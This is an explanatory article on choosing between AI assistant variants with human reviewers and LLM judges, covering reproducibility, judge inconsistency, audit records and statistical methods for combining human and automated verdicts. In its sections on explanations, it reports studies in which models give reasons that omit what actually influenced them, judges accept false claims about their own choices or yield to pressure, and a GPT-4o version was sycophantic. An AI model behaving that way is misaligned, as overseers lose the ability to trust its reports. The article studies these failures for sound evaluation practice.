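Suppose a unanimous panel of judges is right 91% of the time, a voter is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the panel is right in 18.2% of cases (0.91 × 0.20), and only the voter is right in 7.2% (0.09 × 0.80). So when they disagree, the panel is right about 72% of the time. That is a good reason not to treat every such disagreement as the judges' mistake, though the panel is still wrong in about 28% of them.

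If the retailer asks more people, their majority can be more reliable than the panel. The majority of five independent voters, each right 80% of the time, is right about 94% of the time. If that majority disagrees with the unanimous panel, the panel is right only about 39% of the time. People also share some mistakes, so five real voters are less reliable than five independent ones. Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, depending on the test, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the LLM judges.

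This reasoning only applies when one answer is actually better, not when the voter and the judges simply have different tastes.

Unanimous agreement is also very weak evidence when all the judges lack the same fact. If the retailer shortened its return period last week and nobody updated the judges' instructions, all nine may prefer the reply that gives the old period. A single reviewer who has read the new policy would be right to overrule them.

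## Can the choice be checked afterwards?

A reviewer who overrules nine judges may be right, but someone may later ask for evidence. Suppose the retailer releases variant D, complaints rise, and three months later a new manager asks why the team didn't choose C. The manager could reconstruct the decision from the team's records, repeat the comparisons to see whether D wins again, or read the reviewers' reasons for preferring D. Each of these checks is harder than it sounds, whether people or LLM judges made the choice.

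### Reconstructing the decision

To recount the verdicts and check that D won, the manager needs an audit trail: the messages, the replies, every verdict, the reviewers' instructions and the rule for counting ties.

Researchers who publish human evaluations often leave out information that others would need to repeat them. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how a project called ReproHum tried to repeat such evaluations. The team searched two leading publications on language technology for papers from 2018 to 2022, and set aside those with evaluations that would cost too much to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation. In 59 of them, it was unclear how many people had taken part.

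The team then emailed an author of each paper. Only 39% replied, and the team ended up with complete details for 15 papers. Most authors who replied but couldn't help said that they had left a university post, usually as a graduate student, and that the files no longer existed.

More recent papers have similar gaps. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long texts written by models. Only around half included the guidelines those people followed, or justified the qualities they were asked to judge. Very few explained how they had chosen the sample size. The researchers were lenient, giving credit for any information on a point. Companies probably document their informal tests even less, because no outside reviewer has to approve them.

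An LLM judge's decisions are easier to check afterwards than a person's, because software can save every prompt and response automatically. The log should also include the judge's settings and exact version, since a provider can point the same model name at a newer version. Even with a fixed version, the judge's verdicts might change if the provider changes the system that runs the model.

### Repeating human comparisons

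A recount shows whether the team added up the verdicts correctly. To find out whether D would win again, the retailer needs new verdicts.

ReproHum selected six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five before collecting any new verdicts. *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (Reiter, 2023), a blog post by one of the project's leaders, adds that the sixth was flawed too. The flaws included code bugs, randomisation errors, and published results that didn't match the data. Six experiments are too few to show how common such flaws are, but Reiter points out that these came from authors who were willing to share their work and probably cared more about it than those who never replied.

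As a result, the project now corrects and standardises each experiment, has it run twice, and compares the two new results with each other instead of with the original result.

Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, tried to repeat a comparison of how fluently several systems wrote, and couldn't reproduce the original result. They had neither the original participants nor their individual responses, so it is hard to know whether the first result was a fluke or the new participants had different tastes. The retailer should save every verdict with a code for the reviewer, so it can check whether a changed result comes from a few people or a few messages.

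Individual verdicts can be hard to repeat when the answers are close. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers from a well-known dataset. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A ranking of whole models may still be repeatable if the disagreements cancel out.

### Repeating an LLM judge's verdicts

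Asking an LLM judge again costs a fraction of a cent, but the judge may change its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common one. Consistency varied widely, from pairs on which a judge never changed its verdict to one on which no outcome won even half of the 50 trials.

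Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so most real comparisons should be more stable. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the changes may reflect position bias rather than randomness.

The judges ran at a temperature of 1, which makes a model pick its words partly at random. At a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the likeliest next word, one judge still went against its usual verdict 2.8% of the time and the other 7.9%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists several possible causes. For example, a provider processes many customers' requests together, and the mix can slightly alter how the computer rounds its numbers. When two verdicts are almost equally likely, this can change which one the judge gives. Ayyagari measured the inconsistency but didn't establish its cause.

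Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts. The judges compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The table shows how often a verdict differed between two runs, and how often the two runs put different models in the top five:

| Judge | Verdicts that differed | Run pairs with a different top five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | at least 36% |
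| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | at least 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | at least 38% |

Haiku's verdicts almost never changed between runs, but its top five often did because two models were practically tied for fifth place. Each judge's first-place model stayed the same in all ten runs. Random changes in the verdicts therefore had little effect on clear winners but made close rankings unreliable.

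The same is true for the retailer. Suppose D led C by 31 to 29 in the original test, counting ties as half. If 5% of verdicts change in a second run, about three of the 60 will be different, which could put C ahead. So few changes would not reverse a lead of 40 to 20.

Having the judge repeat each comparison and taking the majority verdict makes the result more consistent. Yagubyan calculated that it takes 11 trials per pair, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50 trials. This only identifies the judge's usual verdict, which may still be wrong.

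The judge may also become unavailable. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but Google's platform withdrew the older one during the study. Replacing the judge can change the ranking. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ordered about five of the 45 pairs of models differently. If the retailer's judge is no longer available, the manager can read its old verdicts but can't test it.

A team can avoid this by running a downloadable judge on its own computers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two such judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 300 answers. Each judge gave every answer a score out of 100, three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%.

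The judges' scores were only weakly related to people's, however. Llama's correlation with the average human score was 0.275 and Qwen's was 0.340, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. Among the nine people who scored the answers, the average correlation was 0.967. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. Both judges are small, old models, and a tiny model wrote all the answers, so current judges would probably do much better. But the experiment shows why getting the same result twice isn't evidence that a judge is right.

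### Do people's reasons explain their choices?

If the reviewers left comments, the manager might read that D "explains the next step more clearly". That may be true of D's replies, but the reviewer may have chosen them for a different reason.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that Wu describes, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people described differences in quality that didn't exist. A reviewer who favours the reply on the left may be just as unaware of it, so the team should record each reply's position rather than rely on comments to reveal the bias.

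In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, many gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

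Wu tested whether the same thing happens when people compare AI answers. The 50 participants read two answers side by side, chose the better one, and explained their choice on the next page. In four of each person's comparisons, that page showed the rejected answer, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which contained factual errors, as "specific and accurate".

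Choice blindness therefore carries over to comparing model outputs, but with some limits. The justification page showed only one answer and no label, so people had to rely on memory. The answers came from a dataset of unfamiliar text, and people may have cared little which one won. When other researchers swapped people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed 33% to 50% of the changes. A refund specialist might similarly notice a swapped reply that breaks the policy. Some of Wu's participants may also have noticed a swap without objecting. 40% showed some awareness at some point, including nine who reported none of the swaps at the time but described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

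The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, so the manager shouldn't put much weight on a reviewer's explanation three months later. It doesn't show that the original choices were careless or wrong. The retailer can get better evidence by asking reviewers to write their reasons while both replies are still on screen, and to quote the sentence that decided their choice. The manager can then check whether D's reply contains that sentence and whether the sentence is correct, even if nobody can prove that it caused the choice.

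### Do a judge's reasons explain its verdict?

A model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what actually influenced it, so an LLM judge's explanation may be less trustworthy than it looks, even if the judge wrote it when it made the choice. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving reasoning models hints that clearly affected their answers. *Faithful or Fabricated* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that the models seldom mentioned the hints in their reasoning.

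Tapwal and colleagues tested the explanations of judges that compared two summaries, one by an LLM and one by an older kind of program. They kept the summaries the same and changed only the labels, which were missing, correct, swapped, or replaced with an official-looking but meaningless badge. The labels often influenced both the verdict and the explanation, which would have stayed the same or nearly so if the judge had relied on the text alone. The researchers also separately checked whether the explanation had moved towards the false label in cases where the verdict stayed the same.

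Asking a judge about its choice later is even less informative. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and asked them to explain why. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some of the models that objected seem to have relied on their earlier explanation, which was still in the conversation. When the models first gave only their choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Direct pressure worked on almost all the models, reversing a typical model's choice about 91% of the time.

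An auditor should therefore use the explanation saved with the verdict rather than ask the judge for a new one. Tapwal and colleagues also suggest a procedure that gives the explanation more influence on the verdict. The judge first writes notes on each quality, with quotations, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the answers using only these notes, and the scores decide the winner. The labels had much less influence when the judge worked this way. The notes can still be biased or incomplete, but the manager can compare them with the replies.

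One advantage of LLM judges over people is that a team can experiment on them. If a judge's stated reason for choosing D is that it includes the return period, the retailer can delete that sentence and rerun the comparison several times. If D still wins every time, the sentence probably wasn't decisive. The same test would be much less informative with a person, who would remember the first comparison.

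### Choices that the verdicts don't show

A complete set of verdicts can still be misleading, because someone decided what to compare and which results to keep. The mix of messages alone can determine which model wins a close comparison, so the manager needs to know how the team selected the messages and whether it replaced any after seeing the replies.

The wording of the judge's prompt matters too. Yagubyan wrote two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and tried both on ten questions with each judge. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases, though the pairs were close, so some of these changes may be due to chance. A team that tries several prompts and reports only the one that favours D hides an important part of how it made the decision. A team could do the same with the instructions it gives human reviewers.

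Excluded verdicts can matter just as much. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, the software couldn't read about 24% of Gemini's verdicts, mostly because the judge's response hit the length limit before giving one. Suppose that happens to the retailer in 24 of 100 comparisons, and D wins the remaining 76 by 40 to 36. D's win rate is about 53% if the team drops the unreadable verdicts, but its rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 64%. Ayyagari largely solved the problem by making the judge fill in a fixed form. A team that excludes a careless human reviewer should record why, and whether it already knew that reviewer's verdicts.

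The team also decides when to stop. Suppose it plans up to 1,000 comparisons of two equally good variants, checks after every 100, and stops as soon as the lead is statistically significant. It will declare a false winner about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Readers can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the test stopped early, so the record should include both the planned and the actual number of comparisons. Ayyagari sets a good example by disclosing that one judge's run on another benchmark ended early to save money, and by leaving out that run's results.

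Finally, the verdicts don't show who could overrule them. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but the vote counts from its A/B test would not have shown this. A useful record names the person who made the final decision and includes any objections and the response to them.

### Arena's open data and its customers

Arena is unusually open for a company that ranks models. It has published its ranking code and several sets of votes, which outsiders have used to find weaknesses in its rankings. Huang and colleagues used the individual votes to identify the two that decided first place, and Daynauth and colleagues tested other ways of calculating the scores.

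The vote sets these researchers used contain at most about 245,000 votes, while Arena has counted more than 82 million. An outsider can therefore check the method on a sample, but can't recalculate the current ranking from it. Arena also removes votes that look arbitrary, and an outsider would need to see those votes too to check whether it removes them fairly.

This matters more because Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. That creates a conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that Arena has changed a score to please a customer. As the dispute over undisclosed private variants shows, published votes and code don't reveal how many versions a company tried before it chose one. An independent auditor with access to all the votes, exclusions and private tests could answer such questions without making everything public.

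### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on record-keeping and human oversight mostly apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to log events automatically while it runs. The provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

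These articles cover a system in use, not how a team chose between variants beforehand. An ordinary customer-service assistant isn't high-risk either, although the retailer's could become high-risk if it also assessed whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

Other parts of the Act are more relevant to model selection. Providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation before release, including their main design choices, the reasons for them, and dated and signed test reports (Article 11 and Annex IV). They must keep it for ten years. Since August 2025, Article 53 has also required most developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give regulators these records on request. Neither rule explicitly requires a company to keep side-by-side verdicts or explain why it rejected a particular variant.

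The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, so a company should check which dates apply.

### A decision record for four variants

The retailer's team can keep most of what the manager needs in a short document, with the full data stored alongside it. The example below continues the retailer's test with invented results from a second round. A team that uses an LLM judge should add the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, all its raw responses, and how often its verdicts changed when it repeated a comparison.

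| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release D to replace A. The head of customer service decided this on 20 November 2026. |
| Variants | A: current assistant. B: new instructions. C: newer model. D: both changes. The team saved every model version, instruction and setting. |
| Messages | Round 1: 60 from the September support log, chosen to cover the main types of request. Round 2: 240 others, drawn at random from October. |
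| Reviewers | Round 1: R1. Round 2: R2 and R3, with 120 messages each. All three work in customer support, and none built a variant. |
| Procedure | The software hid the variants' names and showed each variant equally often on the left. Reviewers had the refund policy in front of them. A tie counts as half a win. |
| Plan, fixed before round 2 | Compare C and D on 240 messages, enough for about 190 decisive verdicts if 20% are ties. Release the leader if its 95% interval lies above 50%, otherwise the cheaper variant. Reject any variant that promises a forbidden refund. |
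| Round 1 result | Win rates: D 60%, C 55%, B 47%, A 38%. Head to head, D beat A by 42 to 18 and C by 31 to 29. |
| Round 2 result | D won 115, lost 80 and tied 45. Win rate 57.3%, 95% interval 51.7% to 62.9%. |
| Exclusions | None. D gave no reply to two messages, and the team counted both as losses for D. |
| Stopping point | 240 comparisons, as planned. Nobody saw the totals before the end. |
| Reliability checks | Reviewers chose the left-hand reply in 99 of 195 decisive comparisons. R1 judged 40 of the pairs again and made the same choice as R2 or R3 in 28. |
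| Policy errors | A refund specialist read all 478 replies and found seven errors by C and four by D. None promised a forbidden refund. |
| Reasons | Reviewers wrote them with both replies on screen. The most common reason for choosing D was that it explained the next step. |
| LLM judge | None used. |
| Objections | R3 found D too cheerful with angry customers. The head of customer service, who could have blocked the release, reread 20 such replies and went ahead. R3 still disagrees. |
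| Interests | The developer of B and D helped plan the test but judged no replies. No supplier paid for the test. |
| Files | Messages without personal details, all replies and verdicts, reviewers' instructions, and the code that counted the wins. |
| Reopen the decision if | The refund policy changes, the supplier withdraws D's model, or more than 5% of customers write again about the same problem within a month. |

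## How can a human and an automated judge be combined?

In the retailer's second round, people judged all 240 comparisons of C and D. An LLM judge could have taken over part of that work by narrowing the field beforehand, adding thousands of cheap verdicts to the human ones, deciding only the easy comparisons, or giving a second opinion. (Arena's factuality ranking, in which AI fact-checks carry a quarter of the weight, is another combination.)

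### The machine shortlists and people decide

Suppose the team writes 20 new versions of the assistant's instructions, which form 190 possible pairs. At 190 decisive comparisons per pair, enough to detect a 60% win rate, people would have to make 36,100 comparisons. If a model first cuts the 20 versions to four, only six pairs remain, and people have to make 1,140 comparisons.

Arena's reward-model tool AutoEval, which it launched in July 2026, can do this kind of shortlisting. To rank a new model, Arena takes real prompts and answers from its site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and the gap between the scores becomes a fractional vote:

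vote for A = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If A's score is one point higher, A gets 73% of the vote. Arena combines these votes with the human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual. This takes less than an hour, while collecting human votes takes days. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

To test the tool, Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the later human ranking at more than 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Neither AutoEval nor human votes could separate models within five points of each other.

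This is an impressive result, because a 10-point gap means the better model wins only 51.4% of comparisons. But AutoEval couldn't have reliably chosen between the top two models on Arena's text ranking in November 2026, which were seven points apart, though it could have put both on a shortlist.

The high correlation shows that AutoEval predicts votes, not that it picks better answers. Its reward model learned from the choices of people who like long, cheerful and confident answers and often miss factual errors, so it probably gives such answers higher scores too. Comparing its ranking with more votes can't reveal this, because those votes have the same biases.

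The retailer's refund specialists could correct such a bias, but only among the variants they see, so they couldn't choose an accurate but curt variant that the machine had rejected. The team could add two randomly chosen rejects to the human round. This would probably expose a machine that ranks the variants badly overall, but if only one of the 16 rejects was a mistake, the two random picks would include it only an eighth of the time. Having a specialist read a few replies from every rejected variant would be safer.

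### A few human verdicts correct many automated ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human verdicts to measure how far off the judge's win rate is. Suppose the judge compares C and D on 10,000 messages and D wins 60%. Reviewers and the judge both compare the replies to 200 other randomly chosen messages. D wins 59% of these according to the judge, but 52% according to the reviewers. The judge seems to overstate D's win rate by seven points, so the corrected figure is 53%.

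The judge's bias cancels out on average, but measuring it on only 200 messages adds sampling error. If the judge often disagrees with the reviewers, the correction can add more noise than the extra verdicts remove. The solution is to give the judge a weight, w:

corrected win rate = reviewers' rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of zero ignores the judge, while a weight of one gives the simple correction above. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the weight that minimises the error:

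w = covariance of the two sets of verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's verdicts)

Here n is the number of human verdicts, N is the number of messages that only the judge compared, and the covariance measures how strongly the two sets of verdicts vary together. Suppose the reviewers and the judge each pick D half the time and agree in 80% of comparisons. If a verdict for D counts as 1 and a verdict for C as 0, each set of verdicts has a variance of 0.25. Both pick D in 40% of comparisons, compared with 25% if their choices were unrelated, so the covariance is 0.15. With n = 200 and N = 10,000, the best weight is 0.15 / (1.02 × 0.25), or about 0.59.

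The variance of the corrected win rate is then:

0.25 / 200 − 0.15² / (0.25 × 200 × 1.02) = 0.00081

With the human verdicts alone, the variance would be 0.00125. Reaching 0.00081 without the judge would take 0.25 / 0.00081, or about 310 human verdicts. Adding the 10,000 automated verdicts therefore cuts the standard error from 3.5 percentage points to 2.8, as much as adding about 110 human verdicts would.

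An agreement rate of 80% is optimistic for close variants. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with 39,716 Arena votes that had named a winner, and the model agreed with 68% of them. The table shows how many human verdicts the same 200 human and 10,000 automated verdicts are worth at different rates of agreement:

| Agreement | Worth with the simple correction | Worth with the best weight |
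|---|---|---|
| 60% | 123 | 208 |
| 68% | 155 | 230 |
| 80% | 244 | 309 |
| 90% | 476 | 537 |

Below about 75% agreement, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the judge.

The savings may not justify the cost. At the price Han and Kim paid, judging 10,000 pairs in both orders costs about $60. With 80% agreement, the judge replaces 110 human verdicts, or 5.5 to 9 hours of work, worth $165 to $275 at $30 an hour. With 68% agreement, it replaces 30 verdicts, worth $45 to $75. The retailer also has to pay for the 20,000 replies being judged.

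The correction is still useful if the team would rely on a judge anyway. In tests on Arena data, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that uncorrected verdicts could put models in the wrong order. A similar correction, based on human votes on 10% of the comparisons, brought the judge's ranking closer to the human one.

The method fails if the human sample isn't random. If reviewers pick the messages they find interesting, the judge's bias on those may differ from its bias on the rest. The team also has to measure the bias separately for each pair of variants, because a judge that is fair between C and D may favour D over a variant from another company. The correction also treats the reviewers' choices as right, so if the judge has the refund policy in its prompt and the reviewers have never read it, the correction will remove the benefit of the judge's better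 information.

Public sites often choose which models to compare based on earlier votes, which creates a further problem. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, adapted the method to such sites. They divide each vote's weight by the chance that the site would choose that pair of models, so a vote on a pair with a 1% chance counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 10% chance. They also give the judge a separate weight for each pair, which shrinks towards zero where the judge's verdicts don't help.

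In simulations, this method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But Sargent and colleagues prove that the site must keep sending some randomly chosen comparisons to people as long as the judge is imperfect.

### How much human work a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of correcting its verdicts with human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

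To see why, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, just like the model, yet half of its rejections are wrong, so people still have to check which ones are correct. Even with unlimited verdicts from this judge, 100 human labels would give an estimate of the model's accuracy only as precise as 180 human labels would give without the judge.

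The limit matters most for new models that outperform the available judges. It doesn't strictly apply to the retailer's comparison of C and D, because the proof for side-by-side comparisons requires that the judge's rate of agreement with people be no higher than the model's win rate. That condition doesn't hold if D wins about half the time and the judge agrees with reviewers 80% of the time. Even so, by the formula above, the judge would have to agree with reviewers more than about 85% of the time to double the value of their verdicts, and few judges do that on close variants.

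The savings in practice were also modest. When GPT-4 judged the six models in MT-Bench, the best possible gain came close to doubling the human labels' value for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. (Letting a judge report probabilities instead of yes or no helped somewhat.)

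A judge can save more if checking an answer is much easier than writing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from two to four. The retailer may be able to get a judge this accurate for refund questions by giving it the correct answer to each one.

A high agreement rate alone doesn't guarantee any savings, because it could be no higher than chance would produce (a kappa of zero), in which case the judge's verdicts are useless.

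### The judge decides only the clear cases

A team can also let the judge decide the comparisons it is confident about and send the rest to people. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a way to choose how confident the judge must be. They collected 500 comparisons with human verdicts and started with a very high confidence threshold. They then lowered it step by step as long as they could be 90% sure that the judge's rate of disagreement with people stayed below a chosen limit.

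One system saved money by starting with a small judge model, Mistral 7B, and moving on to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 only when the previous judge wasn't confident enough. If GPT-4 wasn't confident either, the system gave no verdict.

On Arena comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with voters about 78% of the time when it had to decide every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the three judges together decided 63% of cases. They met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

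For the retailer, setting the threshold would use up much of the saving in human work. People would judge 500 of the 1,000 comparisons to set it. If the automated judges then decided 63% of the other 500, people would judge the remaining 184 or so, for a total of about 684. The team would save more if it could reuse the threshold for its next set of variants. In one of Jung and colleagues' experiments, the threshold still worked on models that weren't in the 500 comparisons, although the automated judges decided slightly fewer cases.

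### Does the judge's confidence deserve that role?

An automated judge's confidence must be calibrated before it can be used to decide which comparisons to leave to the judge. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. On the Arena comparisons, accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence reached 85% let it decide 95% of cases, but its agreement with people met the 85% target in only 0.1% of repetitions.

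A better measure of the judge's confidence comes from prompting it five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averaging the results. Confidence is low when these simulated people disagree. This method cut the gap to about 10 points.

The clearest evidence for passing doubtful cases on to people comes from fact-checking, where verdicts can be compared with right answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which people and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI system checked each sentence 50 times, using web search, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

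| Who checked | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| Majority of people | 80.6% correct | 71.3% correct |
| AI system, with people taking the 280 | 89.3% correct | 71.3% correct |

People did worse than the AI system overall but better on the sentences it was unsure about, so passing those to people raised the total by 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

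Cases that are hard for an automated judge tend to be hard for people too. When Jung and colleagues had three to five people review each comparison, an average of 90% of them agreed with the majority in cases the automated judges had decided, but only 82% did in cases the judges had left undecided. The retailer should therefore give each doubtful case to several reviewers.

Confident mistakes, which never reach a person, are the more serious problem. Ba and colleagues tried to find them by giving each verdict from a panel of judges a risk score. The score rose if the panel's vote was close, if a judge's confidence didn't fit what the others' verdicts predicted, or if changes such as swapping the answers affected the verdict. Even in the half of Arena comparisons with the lowest risk, the panel disagreed with the voter 19.5% of the time. Han and Kim cite another result from Arena, where the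 voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when 12 judges all chose the same answer, though some of the voters who disagreed may have been wrong.

These mistakes can also favour one variant. In the retailer's example, the judges decide 316 of the last 500 comparisons. At 85% agreement, about 47 of those verdicts differ from what people would choose. If all 47 wrongly go to D, its win rate in the 500 comparisons is about nine points too high, even though the judges have met their target. The retailer can check for this by having people judge a random tenth of the clear cases as well. It also shouldn't drop the doubtful cases to save time, because that would favour D if C tends to win them.

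### Person and judge decide separately

The judge can instead give a second opinion on every comparison. The reviewer and the judge each record a verdict without seeing the other's. If the two verdicts match, that verdict is final. Otherwise, a second reviewer decides without knowing which verdict came from the judge.

Suppose one reply is better in each of 100 comparisons, and the judge and both reviewers each recognise it 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. The judge and the first reviewer agree on 68 comparisons and are right on 64 of them. The second reviewer gets about 26 of the other 32 right, so the final accuracy is about 90%. This takes 132 human verdicts, compared with 232 if a person replaced the judge.

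The design works less well if the reviewer and the judge make the same mistakes, because nobody rechecks the comparisons they agree on.

People tend to adopt what they are shown, an effect known as anchoring. Showing the reviewer the judge's verdict and asking for corrections can therefore bias the review, though it may seem quicker. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this effect with 410 people who labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions. Some first saw labels suggested by a language model, and others worked without help.

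The majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked for one set of quotes when they weren't shown its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they were. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the increase. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, making health decisions based on data, rose from 4 to 19. People with suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster.

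The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Its average score was 0.47 out of 1 when measured against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons.

Some annotators may have accepted suggestions because the suggested themes were really there. The task was also more open to interpretation than checking a return period, and experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers. But a team can't measure how good its judge is with verdicts from people who have already seen the judge's answer.

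In the retailer's 80% example, a reviewer working alone would disagree with the judge on 16 of its 20 mistakes. If the reviewer saw the judge's verdict first, and anchoring led them to simply accept it half the time, that number would fall to eight. The agreement rate would rise from 68% to 84%, so the process would look more reliable while catching fewer errors.

Reviewers can still get some help from AI. Jain and colleagues showed people different parts of the AI system's work on sentences where its confidence was low. Showing its verdict with its reasoning or confidence made people more likely to repeat its mistakes. Showing only its search results and quotes from web pages raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the system was right, and didn't lower it when the system was wrong. With this help, the accuracy of the whole process rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

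In a later round, though, after the same pool of people had practised, the quotes no longer helped. Showing the full analysis with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than they were working alone. The retailer could show new reviewers the relevant paragraph of the refund policy without a verdict, and check from time to time whether it still helps.

### When may a judge replace a reviewer?

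Using the judge as a second opinion assumes that it is about as good as the reviewer it replaces. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to check this. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely that person and the judge agree with the others.

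Suppose R1, R2, R3 and the judge all compare the same 100 pairs of replies, and the test leaves out R1. For each pair, it counts how many of the other two reviewers agree with the judge and how many agree with R1. The judge does better on 20 pairs, R1 does better on 15, and they do equally well on 65. The judge is therefore at least as good as R1 on 85% of pairs, and R1 is at least as good as the judge on 80%. The judge passes against R1 if the following holds by a statistically significant margin:

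judge's share > R1's share − ε

The allowance ε accounts for a judge being cheaper than a person. If ε is 10 points, the judge exceeds the threshold by 15 points, or about 2.5 standard errors, and passes. If ε is zero, it exceeds the threshold by only five points, or 0.8 standard errors, and fails. The team should therefore fix ε before it sees the results. It then repeats the test for R2 and R3, using a stricter significance level to account for the repeated testing. The judge may replace a reviewer if it passes against at least half of the reviewers, here two of the three.

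Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets, but a team that picks one judge in advance is less likely to succeed than a researcher who can try many.

A newer version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of that chance. It drops the requirement that the same people label every item, which many datasets don't meet. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much disagreement rises. By default, the judge passes if the test can show that the rise is no more than 10%.

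Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations tested, or 47% when each judge used its best prompting method. The result depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passes on news summaries still has to be tested on refund messages. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when people agree with each other clearly more than they would by chance, because otherwise there is no shared standard for the judge to match.

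A judge scores better on both tests when it agrees with people, even if the people are wrong. A judge can also pass when most of its disagreements with the reviewers favour D, so the retailer should check whether the judge and the reviewers give D similar win rates on the 100 pairs.

The test would also take 15 to 25 hours of reviewing, because three reviewers comparing 100 pairs each give 300 verdicts. That is more than the 240 verdicts the retailer needed to choose between C and D, so the test makes sense only if the team plans to use the judge many times.
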